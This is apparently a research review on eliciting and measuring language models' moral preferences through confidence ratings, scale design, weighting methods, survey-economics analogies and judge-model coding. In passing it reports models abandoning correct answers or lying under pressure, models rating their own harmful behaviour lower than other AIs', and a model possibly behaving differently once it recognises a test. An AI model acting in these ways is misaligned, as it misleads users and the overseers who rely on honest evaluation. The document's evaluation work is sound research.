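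Du and colleagues tested whether models answer more consistently when they report higher confidence. They asked four small models how much they resembled the people in 40 short portraits, and gave them 1,613 scenarios, each with a choice between two values and a choice between two actions. The models answered every question ten times and rated their confidence each time. The correlations between confidence and consistency ranged from −.36 to .30, and five of the nine lay within .10 of zero. For Llama-3-8B, the correlation was −.36 on the portraits and .30 on the actions, so even within one model, higher confidence did not reliably indicate more consistent answers. In three further cases, the correlation could not be calculated because the model's answers never changed.

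The same study shows why getting the same answer when a question is repeated is a weak substitute by itself. Mistral-7B gave the same answer to every portrait in all ten repeats, but when the researchers altered the prompts slightly, it kept its original answer only about a fifth of the time. The repeats measured its response to one exact wording, so they are weak evidence that the model has a stable view of itself.

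### Confidence and resistance to pressure

If confidence reflects a settled view, a model's confident answers should be harder to change. Kim and Flanigan tested this in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) by adding remarks that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving reasons. They used two-option factual questions and two-option moral questions with labelled answers. When the strongest remarks favoured the other answer, nine models on average abandoned the labelled one in 31.8% of factual cases and 37.1% of moral cases.

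The gap was much wider among answers the models had given with high confidence, defined as a first-token probability above 0.9. Of these, 19.3% flipped on factual questions, compared with 41.2% on moral questions. High confidence seems to have identified the more robust factual answers but not the more robust moral ones. The comparison is rough because confident answers may come mostly from particular models. It also uses token probabilities, so it doesn't show whether a stated rating would have done better.

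The moral questions may be part of the explanation. Before any pressure, the models matched the labels only 50.3% of the time, and GPT-4o matched them 48.6% of the time, no better than guessing. Half the labelled answers were A and half were B, so a model that nearly always answered "A" would also score about 50%. It would give "A" a high first-token probability even though it had no view on the question. The chance-level score also weakens Kim and Flanigan's main conclusion that models follow good and bad moral advice equally often. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, the answers marked right and wrong should be about equally easy to flip.

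Du and colleagues tested a different kind of pressure by having a second copy of each model argue against the first copy's choice for up to nine rounds. Llama-3-8B changed its choice after a single round in 91.9% of the decision scenarios, while Mistral-7B kept its choice most often. In most models, stated confidence rose over the rounds. The model may have become more committed to its position as it was challenged, but the rise could also come from the style of a long argument, in which each side sounds surer as it goes on. Either way, the final rating would not be a good guide to how sure the model was at the start.

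### Forecasts of a model's own behaviour

We can check a model's forecasts of its own behaviour against what it does, so they are the best test of whether the numbers it states describe the model at all. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured 12 model configurations on nine tests of behaviour, including whether a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects and whether it lies under pressure. They then asked the models to predict how often each behaviour would occur in different situations.

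| What the researchers asked for | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's own rate, given a description of the situation | .04 |
| The rate for capable AI agents in general, given the same description | .16 |
| Which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour in the model | .22 |
| The model's own rate, given its record in other situations | .19 |
| The model's own rate, given the exact test items | .24 |
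| The rate for capable AI agents in general, given the exact test items | .28 |
| Other models' rates for themselves, averaged, given the exact test items | .35 |

Models' predictions of their own behaviour were more accurate when they were shown the test items. A model's prediction for AI agents in general was at least as accurate as its prediction for itself, and other models' descriptions of themselves were more accurate than either. The average of other models' measured behaviour, which requires no questions, correlated with the model's own behaviour at .53. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of how they differ from one another.

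Measurement noise can't explain all of this. The researchers estimated how well a perfect forecaster could have done, and predictions based on the exact items typically reached about a quarter of that limit. The leading models did not predict their own behaviour better than the smaller ones did. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its forecasts of that behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour, so the forecasts partly described the model as it was before training.

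The one reliable effect of asking in the first person was that the models' forecasts of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. This bias in their own favour may matter less for the office dilemma, because both options are defensible. It would matter more if the model inferred that its developer preferred one of them.

The third row is relevant to choosing between ratings and forced choices. The models' answers matched their behaviour better when they compared two situations than when they estimated a rate. On some tests the estimates were almost constant. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject. A comparison gets some information from a model even when the model would give both situations the same number.

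### Confidence and abstention on factual questions

The strongest evidence that stated confidence reflects something a model uses comes from factual questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had four models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen answer. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The models then answered the same questions with an added option to abstain.

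Stated confidence levels and token probabilities both predicted when a model would abstain. The stated levels were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they still improved the prediction of abstention in every model. They must therefore contain some information about the model's later behaviour that the token probabilities don't.

The researchers also identified the direction in which Gemma 3 27B's internal activity differed between confident and unconfident answers, then shifted the activity along it. Shifting it towards confidence reduced abstention, and shifting it the other way increased abstention. This makes it unlikely that confidence and abstention are linked only by a shared cause, such as the difficulty of the question.

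These results concern the belief that an answer is correct, and they may not extend to preferences. A model can lack the knowledge to answer a factual question, and training gives it many chances to learn to recognize when it does. It is less clear what a low rating on the office dilemma would measure. The same method would be easy to apply to preferences, however. A researcher could collect confidence ratings under forced choice, then repeat the dilemmas with "equal" and "decline to answer" as extra options. Low ratings would be measuring something like how close the two options are for the model if they predicted "equal", but more likely how sensitive the subject is if they predicted refusals.

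Differences in design may also explain why confidence did better in Kumaran and colleagues' study than in Du and colleagues' study. Kumaran and colleagues used larger models, described each confidence level in words and asked for the rating in a separate prompt. Du and colleagues asked for the choice, the confidence and a reason in one reply.

### How the scale changes the answer

Changing the answer format can reverse a model's apparent view. Camuffo and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the claim that one business plan was better than another and collected 20 answers in each of three formats: yes or no, a five-point agreement scale, and a probability from 0 to 100. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered "No" when it had to say yes or no, but leaned towards "Yes" on both scales. The o4-mini model was more consistent.

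Some disagreement between these formats is legitimate, because a degree of agreement is not a probability. Someone who gives the claim a 60% chance of being true might agree with it only mildly, but should not answer "No". A bias towards the word "no", like the one Huang measured in other models, would explain GPT-4o-mini's reversal and would not affect either numerical format.

Smaller design choices also change the ratings. GPT-5's average rating for one business plan over another rose from 54.6 to 65.0 when it reasoned at length, and its ratings varied more. When a plan was scored on ten criteria, asking for all ten scores in one prompt instead of separately shifted GPT-4o's average on one criterion by about 15 points. Researchers who want independent ratings of TELL and KEEP should therefore ask for them in separate prompts.

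Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, varied only the scale. Five current models scored 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity on 16 scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed whole numbers only or any value, and came with or without negative numbers. Changing one of these features moved the average score by about a tenth of the scale. When scores were divided into low, middle and high, about 20% of texts changed category. Giving the models a detailed scoring guide did not help.

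Toxicity scores changed most, especially when negative numbers were added. Jo and colleagues point out that toxicity ranges from none to a lot, whereas sentiment ranges between two opposites. The bottom of a scale from −5 to +5 suggests the opposite of toxicity, while the bottom of a scale from 0 to 10 suggests only its absence. Moral acceptability has the same ambiguity. A 0 out of 10 for keeping the secret might mean that there is nothing good about keeping it, or that keeping it is seriously wrong.

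### Building a better rating

Huang's rating scale shows how far careful construction can reduce these problems. One wording of the question asked "How morally acceptable is it to…", followed by a course of action. A second asked whether the action was right, and a third asked whether one should do it. Each wording appeared with a scale of 0 to 10 and one of 0 to 100, and each scale appeared with the favourable end at the top and at the bottom. This gave 12 versions for each of the two courses of action, or 24 in all, each sent as a separate request.

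After converting every rating to a range from 0 to 1, Huang subtracted the average for one course from the average for the other. For the office dilemma,

θ = average acceptability of TELL − average acceptability of KEEP.

If TELL averages 0.70 and KEEP averages 0.50, θ is 0.20. θ can range from −1 to 1. Subtracting one average from the other also removes the effect of rating everything generously, since that raises both averages equally.

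Across the 23 model configurations, changing the version of the question typically moved θ by 0.10 to 0.21, with a median of 0.14. A single version could therefore easily put the office dilemma anywhere from 0.06 to 0.34. Averaging all 12 versions would reduce that uncertainty to about 0.04, if their errors are independent. The bias in the yes/no answers reached 0.91 on a scale with the same range, much more than the typical shift between versions.

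The differences between versions were also small compared with the differences between dilemmas. Huang calculated that the dilemmas themselves accounted for between 79% and 97% of the variation. One version chosen at random would therefore put a model's dilemmas in roughly the right order, even if it got the distances between them wrong.

Repeating an identical question adds little information. At temperature 1, 40% of the repeated questions produced the same rating every time, and in the median configuration repeats accounted for about 10% of the variation between versions. Most of the rest came from the wording, the direction of the scale and the combination of the two. Switching between 0–10 and 0–100 accounted for 2–3%. Researchers with a fixed budget should therefore add new wordings and reversed scales before adding more repeats.

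Reversing the scale also helps to explain odd results. Gemini 3 Flash rated several sacrifices for the greater good as highly acceptable when other models rejected them. On one dilemma its θ was 0.99, while the average for the other models was −0.67. Huang concluded that the model judged these cases differently and was not reading the scale backwards, because it gave high numbers when high meant acceptable and low numbers when low did, and its written reasons matched its ratings.

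Even on a good scale, a θ of 0.20 measures a difference in acceptability, which may not match the strength of a preference. Different models may also use the numbers differently. Subtracting one rating from the other discards information, because θ is zero whether a model rates TELL and KEEP both at 0.9 (both acceptable) or both at 0.1 (both unacceptable). Researchers should therefore report the two ratings as well as the difference.

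## Using confidence ratings to weight, filter or grade choices

Suppose a model answers the office dilemma ten times. It picks TELL six times, with a confidence of 55 each time, and KEEP four times, with a confidence of 90 each time. It picks TELL more often but reports much higher confidence when it picks KEEP. TELL's share of the result can range from 60% to 0%, depending on how a researcher combines the choices and ratings.

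### Five uses of the same ten answers

| What the researcher does | Result | Question the result answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reports confidence beside the choice | TELL 60%; average confidence 55 for TELL and 90 for KEEP | How often does the model pick TELL, and how sure does it say it is? |
| Weights each choice by its confidence | TELL 48% | What share of all the stated confidence went to TELL? |
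| Drops answers below 70 | TELL 0% of the four left | When the model says it is sure, how often does it pick TELL? |
| Recodes every TELL below 70 as KEEP | TELL 0% of all ten | How often would the model tell if it acted only on a confident TELL? |
| Puts choice and confidence on one signed scale | −0.26 | Which way do the answers lean on average, if 50 means no lean? |

Reporting the ratings beside the choices requires the fewest assumptions, as long as the researcher averages the ratings separately for each option. Averaging the ratings from all ten answers together gives 69, a confidence the model never stated. However, a choice rate and two averages per dilemma don't produce a ranking.

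Weighting produces a single number. With c as the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1,

weighted share of TELL = (sum of c over the TELL answers) / (sum of c over all answers) = 3.3 / 6.9 = 0.48.

Weighting by the raw rating assumes that an answer rated 90 should count about 1.6 times as much as one rated 55. That is only reasonable if 0 means no confidence. With two options, a model might use 50 to mean no confidence, since a coin flip would be right half the time. Subtracting 50 from every rating before weighting leaves 5 for each TELL and 40 for each KEEP, and TELL's share falls from 48% to 16%. Weighting can also distort a ranking of values. If a model states high confidence whenever safety is involved, the dilemmas about safety will have the most influence on the fitted scale.

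Dropping unsure answers assumes that they reveal little about the model's preference. The filtered share is the number of TELLs at or above the cutoff divided by the number of all answers at or above it. In the example, it is 60% for any cutoff up to 55 and 0% for any cutoff from 56 to 90, so a small change in the cutoff can reverse the result. The higher cutoffs also leave only four of the ten answers. If a model uses only a small part of the confidence scale, a cutoff may remove almost no answers. In the trolley experiment by Dasdan and colleagues, a cutoff of 8 out of 10 would have kept at least 27 of the 31 replies, including several that made no recommendation.

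Recoding keeps all ten answers in the total but changes some of them. Here it gives 0%, the same as dropping, but the two usually differ. If one of the six TELLs had a confidence of 80, dropping would give one TELL out of five (20%) and recoding one out of ten (10%). Recoding needs the strongest assumption of the five methods, which is that an unsure TELL is really a KEEP.

The signed scale gives TELL a direction d of +1 and KEEP a direction of −1, and averages d × (2c − 1):

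[6 × (+1) × 0.10 + 4 × (−1) × 0.80] / 10 = −0.26.

This is the same as treating each rating as the probability that the chosen option is the better one. A TELL at 55 then gives TELL a probability of 0.55, and a KEEP at 90 gives it 0.10. The average is 0.37, which becomes −0.26 when rescaled from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 1. If the model was instead using 0 to mean "not sure at all", the formula would wrongly count a hesitant TELL at 30 in favour of KEEP, with a score of −0.4. Using d × c avoids this, but in the example it gives −0.03, which is almost neutral.

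Combining the choice and the confidence rating into one score also hides how the score arose. Five TELLs and five KEEPs, all at full confidence, average to zero, and so do ten answers at a confidence of 50. A related problem is that answers already at the top of the confidence scale can't become stronger. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026), 2,159 people each judged two dilemmas, giving a verdict and a confidence rating on a four-point scale. Most then saw how other people had judged the dilemma, and all of them answered again. The researchers counted a judgement as weakened if the verdict changed or the confidence fell, and as strengthened if the verdict stayed the same and the confidence rose. Only 1,924 of the 4,318 judgements could become stronger, because the others had started at the top of the scale. Models that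 rate nearly everything near the top would leave even less room for an increase.

### Certainty corrections in valuation surveys

We can't tell from the ten answers alone which of these figures is the most useful. Economists have faced the same problem for decades in surveys that ask what people would pay for things like a cleaner river, and they have sometimes checked the answers against real payments. People tend to say yes too often when no money changes hands. *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys* (Loomis, 2014) cites three statistical reviews that put the median overstatement at between 1.35 and about 3 times the real amount.

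Li and Mattsson (1995) took an early approach that resembles weighting in *Discrete Choice under Preference Uncertainty*. They assumed that people who don't fully know their own valuation may give the wrong answer. They asked respondents how confident they were, from 0 to 100%, and treated less confident answers as more likely to be wrong. Almost 14% of those who said yes gave a confidence below 50%, and those answers would all count as a no on the signed scale above.

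In *Using donation mechanisms to value nonuse benefits from public goods* (1997), Champ, Bishop and colleagues compared hypothetical donations with real ones, a benchmark that Li and Mattsson lacked. They asked one group for an actual donation towards removing roads near the Grand Canyon, and asked another group whether they would donate. Those in the second group who said yes then rated, from 1 to 10, how certain they were that they would really pay. The researchers recoded the less certain yeses as noes until the hypothetical donations matched the real ones. Champ and others repeated the procedure with wind power in Wisconsin and a project to reintroduce whooping cranes. In each of the three studies, fewer than half of those who said yes gave a 10.

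Karen Blumenschein and colleagues used words instead of numbers, asking people whether they were "probably sure" or "definitely sure". *Eliciting Willingness to Pay without Bias using Follow-up Certainty Statements* (Blomquist, Blumenschein and Johannesson, 2009) compared the two methods in three experiments at pharmacies in Kentucky. The experiments offered patients a programme to help manage their diabetes, asthma or blood fats at prices from $15 to $80. Some patients could buy it, and others only said whether they would. The table shows the share of patients who bought the programme and the share of hypothetical yeses that remained after each correction.

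| Programme | Really bought it | All hypothetical yeses | Yeses rated 8 or higher out of 10 | "Definitely sure" yeses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 26% | 45% | 36% | 24% |
| Asthma | 12% | 38% | 23% | 14% |
| Blood fats | 25% | 32% | 28% | 26% |

Counting only the "definitely sure" answers came closest in all three experiments, but the groups were small, with 11 to 23 real buyers per experiment.

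Recoding yeses can only lower the total, so it will reduce an overstatement even if the ratings are meaningless. A researcher could get the same improvement by recoding yeses at random. Better evidence comes from people who answered the hypothetical question and then received the real offer. Blomquist and colleagues pooled 118 people who had said yes to chocolates, sunglasses or the blood-fat programme, and fitted the chance that each one went on to buy:

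P(buys) = Φ(−4.635 + 0.530 × certainty + 1.869 × share saying yes at that price),

where Φ is the bell-curve function from the Thurstonian model. For the diabetes programme at $80, where the share was 17%, the formula gives someone with a certainty of 5 about a 5% chance of buying and someone with a 10 about an 84% chance. The chance reaches 50% at a certainty of 8.15, which was the cutoff they used at that price. The ratings therefore did separate buyers from non-buyers. In another analysis of the diabetes experiment, a higher price clearly put people off when the only yeses counted were the "definitely sure" ones, but had no clear effect when they were the "probably sure" ones.

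Economists usually recode only unsure yeses because, in the same experiments, none of the 212 people who said no to the hypothetical offer and then got the real one bought. Nobody has shown a similar asymmetry between TELL and KEEP. Without that evidence, recoding unsure TELLs as KEEP while leaving unsure KEEPs alone biases the results toward KEEP.

Unsure answers are harder to correct when a question has more than two options, because there is no single opposite answer to change them to. Ready, Champ and Lawton developed a correction for this case in *Using respondent uncertainty to mitigate hypothetical bias in a stated choice experiment* (2010). Hypothetical choices in their study gave values three times as high as choices with real payment, and the correction dealt with the difference. An expanded choice that offers TELL, KEEP and a compromise would need a similar correction.

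### The dispute over the cutoff

Loomis counted ten cases in which researchers corrected an estimate by recoding and compared it with actual payments. Recoding removed the bias in six, reduced it in two and overshot in two. The results depend on the confidence cutoff, and economists disagree about where to set it. Several studies found that a cutoff of 7 or 8 matched real payments best, but Blomquist and colleagues needed 9.5 for diabetes and 10 for the other two programmes. In the diabetes experiment, raising the cutoff from 7 to 10 cut the estimated average amount people would pay from $34.32 to $16.96, compared with $19.78 in real purchases.

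The lower cutoffs come partly from studies of donations, which are an imperfect benchmark. People may give less than a project is worth to them because they expect others to pay for it. They may also agree too readily to a hypothetical donation, since agreeing costs nothing and might get the project started. But both tendencies widen the gap between what people say they would give and what they actually give, so donation studies should need higher cutoffs than purchase studies. The lower cutoffs must have some other cause, such as the type of good or the people in the sample.

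Even the numerical rating that matches "definitely sure" varies between studies. The matching cutoff was between 9 and 10 in the pharmacy experiments, while Koford, in *What Differences Do Certainty and Cheap Talk Make*, found that 8 or higher was the closest match in a survey about paying for education.

Moore, Bishop and colleagues (2009), in *Accounting for Respondent Uncertainty to Improve Willingness-to-Pay Estimates*, call the choice of cutoff "completely arbitrary" when there are no payments to compare it with, and question the need for a survey when there are. They also point out that recoding is inconsistent, because researchers use the ratings to show that people are unsure and then analyse the recoded answers with a model that assumes people know exactly what they would do.

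Their alternative leaves the answers unchanged. It assumes that each person has some probability of really paying and says yes if that probability is above a minimum, which the researchers estimate from the data. The certainty rating indicates how far above the minimum the person is. In the whooping crane study, this method lowered the hypothetical values until they were statistically indistinguishable from the values based on actual donations, without using those donations in the fit. The result is impressive but comes from one dataset.

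A simpler response is to report the result at several cutoffs, as Champ, Moore and Bishop (2009) recommend. They also found that the corrected answers resembled real payments at every amount they asked about. This is a stricter test than matching the average, because an average can be correct when errors at high and low prices cancel. For the office dilemma, a researcher could report that TELL has 60% with no cutoff and 0% at 60, 70, 80 or 90. Readers would then see that the result depends entirely on whether answers with a confidence of 55 count.

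### What could replace payment for a model

Researchers could validate these surveys because people could face the same decision for real. The nearest equivalent for a model is a task in which it can act. A researcher could give the model control of a simulated office inbox containing the secret and the colleague's plans, and record whether it sends a warning. In separate runs, the model would only say what it would do and how sure it was. The same model can do both without its first answer influencing the second, as a person's may.

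With enough dilemmas of this kind, the researcher could fit a formula, like the one for the pharmacy patients, that predicts action from choice and confidence. It would show whether a TELL at 55 leads to a warning less often than a TELL at 90, and whether a low-confidence KEEP ever leads to one. It would also answer Moore and colleagues' question, since researchers could fit the formula to dilemmas they can stage and apply it to others that are too difficult to stage.

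The formula may not transfer, though. Blomquist and colleagues based theirs mostly on chocolates and sunglasses, and it predicted an average payment of $17.37 for the asthma programme, compared with $10.27 from real purchases. The inbox, like a donation, is also an imperfect benchmark. A model might fail to send the warning because it never opened the right message, or it might behave differently because it recognises the inbox as a test. The task choices that Wang and colleagues used are easier to interpret, since the model has to do the task it picks, but converting temperatures is very different from breaking a promise.

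### Models that use the scale differently

Suppose a second model makes the same choices, six TELLs and four KEEPs, but rates its confidence at 85 for TELL and 92 for KEEP. Like the first model, it gives KEEP the higher ratings, but its results look quite different.

| | First model (55 and 90) | Second model (85 and 92) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice rate for TELL | 60% | 60% |
| Weighted by confidence | 48% | 58% |
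| Answers below 70 dropped | 0% | 60% |
| Mean signed score | −0.26 | +0.08 |

The second model may be more confident, or it may just tend to give higher numbers. People also differ in the numbers they give for similar levels of confidence. Among the pharmacy patients who were "probably sure", the average rating was 7.47 in the diabetes experiment, 6.50 in the asthma experiment and 4.75 in the blood-fat experiment, although the last figure comes from only four people.

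Researchers can rescale each model's ratings against its own range. If the second model's ratings run from 80 to 95 over all the dilemmas, stretching that range to 0–100 turns 85 into 33 and 92 into 80. TELL's weighted share then drops from 58% to 38%. Converting ratings to ranks is less sensitive to a single extreme rating, but it can't separate the many answers that share a rating.

Rescaling assumes that all the models are equally confident overall and differ only in how they express it. It removes any real difference in overall confidence between models, and it magnifies the noise when a model's ratings vary for no reason. The result also depends on the other dilemmas in the set. Adding one that the model rates at 20 would change the rescaled value of an 85 rating from 33 to 87. It is therefore safer to compare models by their choice rates and report the ratings separately. Rescaled ratings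 are more useful for finding which dilemmas a single model is least sure about.

It would be better to compare ratings by what they predict. If one model repeats its choice 80% of the time after giving a confidence rating of 55, and another does so after giving an 85, the two ratings can reasonably be treated as equal. This works only for models whose ratings predict something, and the ratings of the small models that Du and colleagues tested mostly did not.

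### Confidence before or after the choice

In the valuation surveys, the certainty question usually follows the yes-or-no question. Some surveys combine the two into one question, with answers from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Moore and colleagues cite a study of a green electricity programme in which both designs gave estimates close to the real participation rate but different estimates of how quickly people dropped out as the price rose. The order and form of the questions can therefore affect the results even when the estimate of overall participation looks right.

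The order has a more direct effect on a language model, because each token depends on the ones before it. When a model answers "A, 65", it writes the 65 after the A, so the rating describes a choice that may have been nearly random. In the running example, the TELL answers imply a 55% probability that telling is better, and the KEEP answers imply 10%. All ten answers should imply roughly the same figure if every rating reported the same underlying probability. Either the model read the dilemma differently in different runs, or its rating partly justified the letter it had just written.

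Asking for the confidence rating before the choice prevents the choice from influencing the rating. But the model can't rate its confidence in a choice it hasn't made, so the number may instead reflect how clear-cut the dilemma seems. After writing a high rating such as 90, the model may also choose as if the answer were obvious.

Kumaran and colleagues avoided part of the problem by showing the model its answer in a new prompt and asking for the rating there. With preferences, a researcher could go further and show the model each option in a separate prompt, as if the model had chosen that option. If the ratings are probabilities, those for TELL and KEEP should add up to 100. If the model gives 80 to both, it is mostly endorsing whichever answer it is shown, and its ratings shouldn't be used as weights.

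Researchers should also collect some choices without asking for a rating. If the model chooses TELL at a different rate when it also has to give a rating, the rating question has altered its choices, and weighting them afterward cannot undo that.

### Ratings without a choice

Some replies contain a rating but no choice, such as the eleven trolley replies that left the decision to the reader. Weighting and recoding can't be applied to these replies, because the confidence isn't attached to an option. A signed scale can give such a reply a direction of 0, but the score is then 0 whatever the rating, so a model that is 90% sure the two options are equally good gets the same score as one that has no idea which is better.

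Suppose two more replies to the office dilemma discuss both sides, choose neither and each give a confidence of 80. Scoring them as zero moves the mean signed score from −0.26 to −0.22, while leaving them out keeps it at −0.26. Including their ratings raises the model's mean confidence from 69 to about 71, even though it now picks a side in a smaller share of replies. Researchers should therefore code whether a reply makes a choice before they use its rating, and report the ratings of undecided replies separately.

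A single question with answers from "definitely keep the secret" to "definitely tell" avoids detached ratings, since every answer has a position. But the researcher still has to turn the words into numbers. Blomquist and colleagues describe a study that assigned the five answers from "definitely no" to "definitely yes" probabilities of 0, 0.15, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, then compared the results with other assignments, including one that counted only "definitely yes". A model that always answers "not sure" has a 50% chance of telling under the first assignment and no chance if only "definitely yes" counts.

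## Turning free responses into preferences

A free-response prompt contains no letters, labels or scales that could bias the model's answer. But a person, a matching rule or a judge model has to code the reply before it can be used as data, and this step can add errors.

Coders can record which course of action the model chooses in its reply (transcription), or they can infer the values the reply expresses from its arguments or their order (value inference). Transcription has proved far more reliable.

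### A coding scheme for the office dilemma

| Type of reply | Example | Decision | Values a coder might infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | I would warn them today. Nobody should lose money because I kept quiet. | TELL | Care, honesty, perhaps fairness |
| Conditional, one outcome | I would ask to be released from my promise. If that failed, I would still give a warning. | TELL | Loyalty, honesty, care |
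| Conditional, two outcomes | If the loss were small, I would keep the secret. If it could ruin them, I would tell. | Non-answer (conditional) | Care, loyalty |
| Balanced | Honesty and loyalty both matter here, and reasonable people would disagree. | Non-answer (balanced) | Honesty, loyalty |

To fill in the decision column, the coder looks at what the model would finally do, whatever it argues along the way, and follows every branch of a conditional reply. If all the branches end in the same action, the reply is committed. The second reply is committed because the other colleague gets the information either way. The third depends on the size of the loss, which the dilemma leaves out. If the dilemma stated the size, the same words might count as a decision.

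Researchers need to decide in advance how to code hedges such as "probably". It also helps to code conditional and balanced replies separately, since a researcher may later want to treat them differently.

There are no comparable rules for coding the last column. The clear reply never uses the word "honesty", and a coder could reasonably say it expresses only care.

### What the Political Compass experiments changed

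Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) made an influential early case for free responses in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They studied the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Each proposition has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that gave the test to language models used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

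The researchers first listed the four answers without telling the model to choose. Four of the ten models never gave a usable answer, and even the most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, gave one only 75.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 95% stressed that the model could not express an opinion. Most argued both sides, but 22% argued for only one. The matching rule counted those replies as invalid, although a human coder might have found a stance in some.

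The researchers then added increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest was to answer only with the label, and the strongest included a warning that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 still gave almost no usable answers. GPT-3.5 gave them at least 80.6% of the time, while the Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. Comparisons of forced answers across models therefore depend partly on which instruction the researcher used.

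Finally, they dropped the listed answers and asked two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, to write a text, such as a blog post, expressing an opinion on each proposition. GPT-4 coded each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when it chose from the list and mostly disagreed when it wrote freely. Mistral did the same on 23, and neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition.

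That one-sidedness makes the result harder to interpret. If free writing simply revealed the models' views more accurately, some answers should have moved towards agreement. The models may have agreed too readily with listed propositions, or the writing task may have made them more likely to disagree. The prompts also differed in more than format, since the multiple-choice version included the warning about losing a job, while the open-ended version asked for a clear stance and often set up a role, such as speaking on a podcast. Asking the models to write about each proposition and its negation would help, because a model that disagrees with both shows a tendency to disagree.

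Free responses were also only somewhat more stable than answers chosen from a list. Röttger and colleagues used ten wordings in each format. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself between wordings on 23 propositions when it chose from listed answers and on 13 when it wrote freely. Mistral did so on 14 and 10, respectively.

To check GPT-4's coding, two of the researchers labelled 200 of the texts. GPT-4 matched their agreed labels on all of GPT-3.5's texts and 99% of Mistral's, whereas always answering "disagree" would have matched 79% of the sample. However, every prompt had asked for a clear stance, and only ten of the 200 texts lacked one, so the test included few of the cases that coders find difficult.

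### How well judge models transcribe decisions

Huang has since run a much larger test on moral dilemmas and newer models. Huang gave 21 of the 23 model configurations twenty dilemmas in twelve wordings, with four or five repeats of each. One wording instructed the model to decide, to give a single course of action in its own words, and not to answer with yes, no or a letter. Two judge models, a Claude Opus model and a GPT model, then classified each reply as choosing one of two courses of action or making no clear commitment.

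| Outcome | Replies |
|---|---|
| Both judges recorded the same decision | 22,471 |
| Both judges recorded no clear commitment | 111 |
| One judge recorded a decision and the other did not | 159 |
| The Claude judge refused to code the reply | 294 |
| The judges recorded opposite decisions | 0 |
| Total | 23,035 |

The first row is the 97.5% commitment rate mentioned earlier. It slightly understates how often the models decided, because more than half of the remaining replies are ones that a judge refused to assess. All 294 refusals concerned the two dilemmas about veterinary care, and the GPT judge found a clear decision in 291 of those replies. A refusal in the data can therefore come from the judge even when the model being studied answered clearly.

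Where both judges gave a code, they agreed 99.3% of the time. Raw agreement can be high by luck when one code is very common, so researchers often report kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Given how often each judge used each code, chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement. The observed agreement was 99.3%, so kappa is (0.993 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.985.

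All 159 disagreements were about whether a reply committed to anything. One dilemma about an endowment accounted for 77 of them, roughly 6% of the replies to that dilemma, compared with 0.7% overall. A judge that looks nearly perfect across a whole set can therefore still introduce noticeable error on one dilemma.

The instruction to decide probably raised the commitment rate. It also made the judges' work easier, since a model told to state one course of action tends to write something a judge can classify. Suppose a looser prompt made 30% of replies borderline, and the judges agreed on only 73% of those, as they did in Huang's sample of difficult cases. Overall agreement would then fall to about 92%, even if the judges agreed on all the other replies. That estimate is pessimistic, since Huang picked some of the difficult cases because the judges had disagreed on them, but it shows how much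 the 99.3% agreement depended on the prompt.

### Auditing a judge

A judge model is a language model too, so it may favour whichever course its prompt lists first, or be influenced by the names of the codes. Huang checked for both faults by re-coding part of the data. One check swapped the order of the two courses in the judge's prompt, and another replaced the code names, PRO and ANTI, with neutral labels whose meanings also switched. In a third check, each judge coded the same reply three times.

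| Check | Claude judge | GPT judge |
|---|---|---|
| Codes that changed when the courses swapped order | 2 of 2,269 | 9 of 2,304 |
| Codes that changed under neutral labels | 2 of 1,130 | 3 of 1,152 |
| Replies that did not get the same code all three times | 5 of 2,273 | 17 of 2,304 |

In each of these changes, the judge found a decision in one version and no commitment in the other, so no decision turned into its opposite.

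The repeats are needed to interpret the other two rows. For 17 replies, one of the GPT judge's three codes differed from the other two. In each of those cases, two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree, so any two runs would differ on about 11 replies. Swapping the order of the courses changed nine, so it had no visible effect beyond the judge's ordinary variation. Without the repeats, a researcher might have mistaken those nine changes for a small position bias.

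A second judge from another company also guards against the risk that a judge reads replies from its own model family more favourably or more easily. Huang's judges agreed on 98.9% of replies from Anthropic's models, 99.6% from OpenAI's and 100% from Google's, so agreement depended little on which company's model wrote the reply. But two judges can make the same mistake, especially if they learned from similar text.

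Both judges might, for instance, record the decision they would have made themselves. The results for Gemini 3 Flash are some evidence against this. Gemini disagreed sharply with the other models on several dilemmas, so if the judges had been filling in the usual answer, the codes for its replies should have followed the other models' views. Instead, they followed Gemini's own acceptability ratings, with a correlation of .80. A more direct test would be to write replies that defend an unpopular choice and check whether the judges record that choice.

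Human checks are the remaining safeguard. Huang coded 120 replies without seeing the judges' codes. The replies were chosen largely because they were difficult, and included some on which the judges had disagreed, some that a judge had called uncommitted, and some that answered dilemmas where the model was close to indifferent.

| Comparison on the difficult replies | Same code | Opposite decisions |
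|---|---|---|
| Huang and the Claude judge | 87.9% of 116 | 0 |
| Huang and the GPT judge | 78.3% of 120 | 1 |
| The two judges | 73.3% of 116 | 0 |
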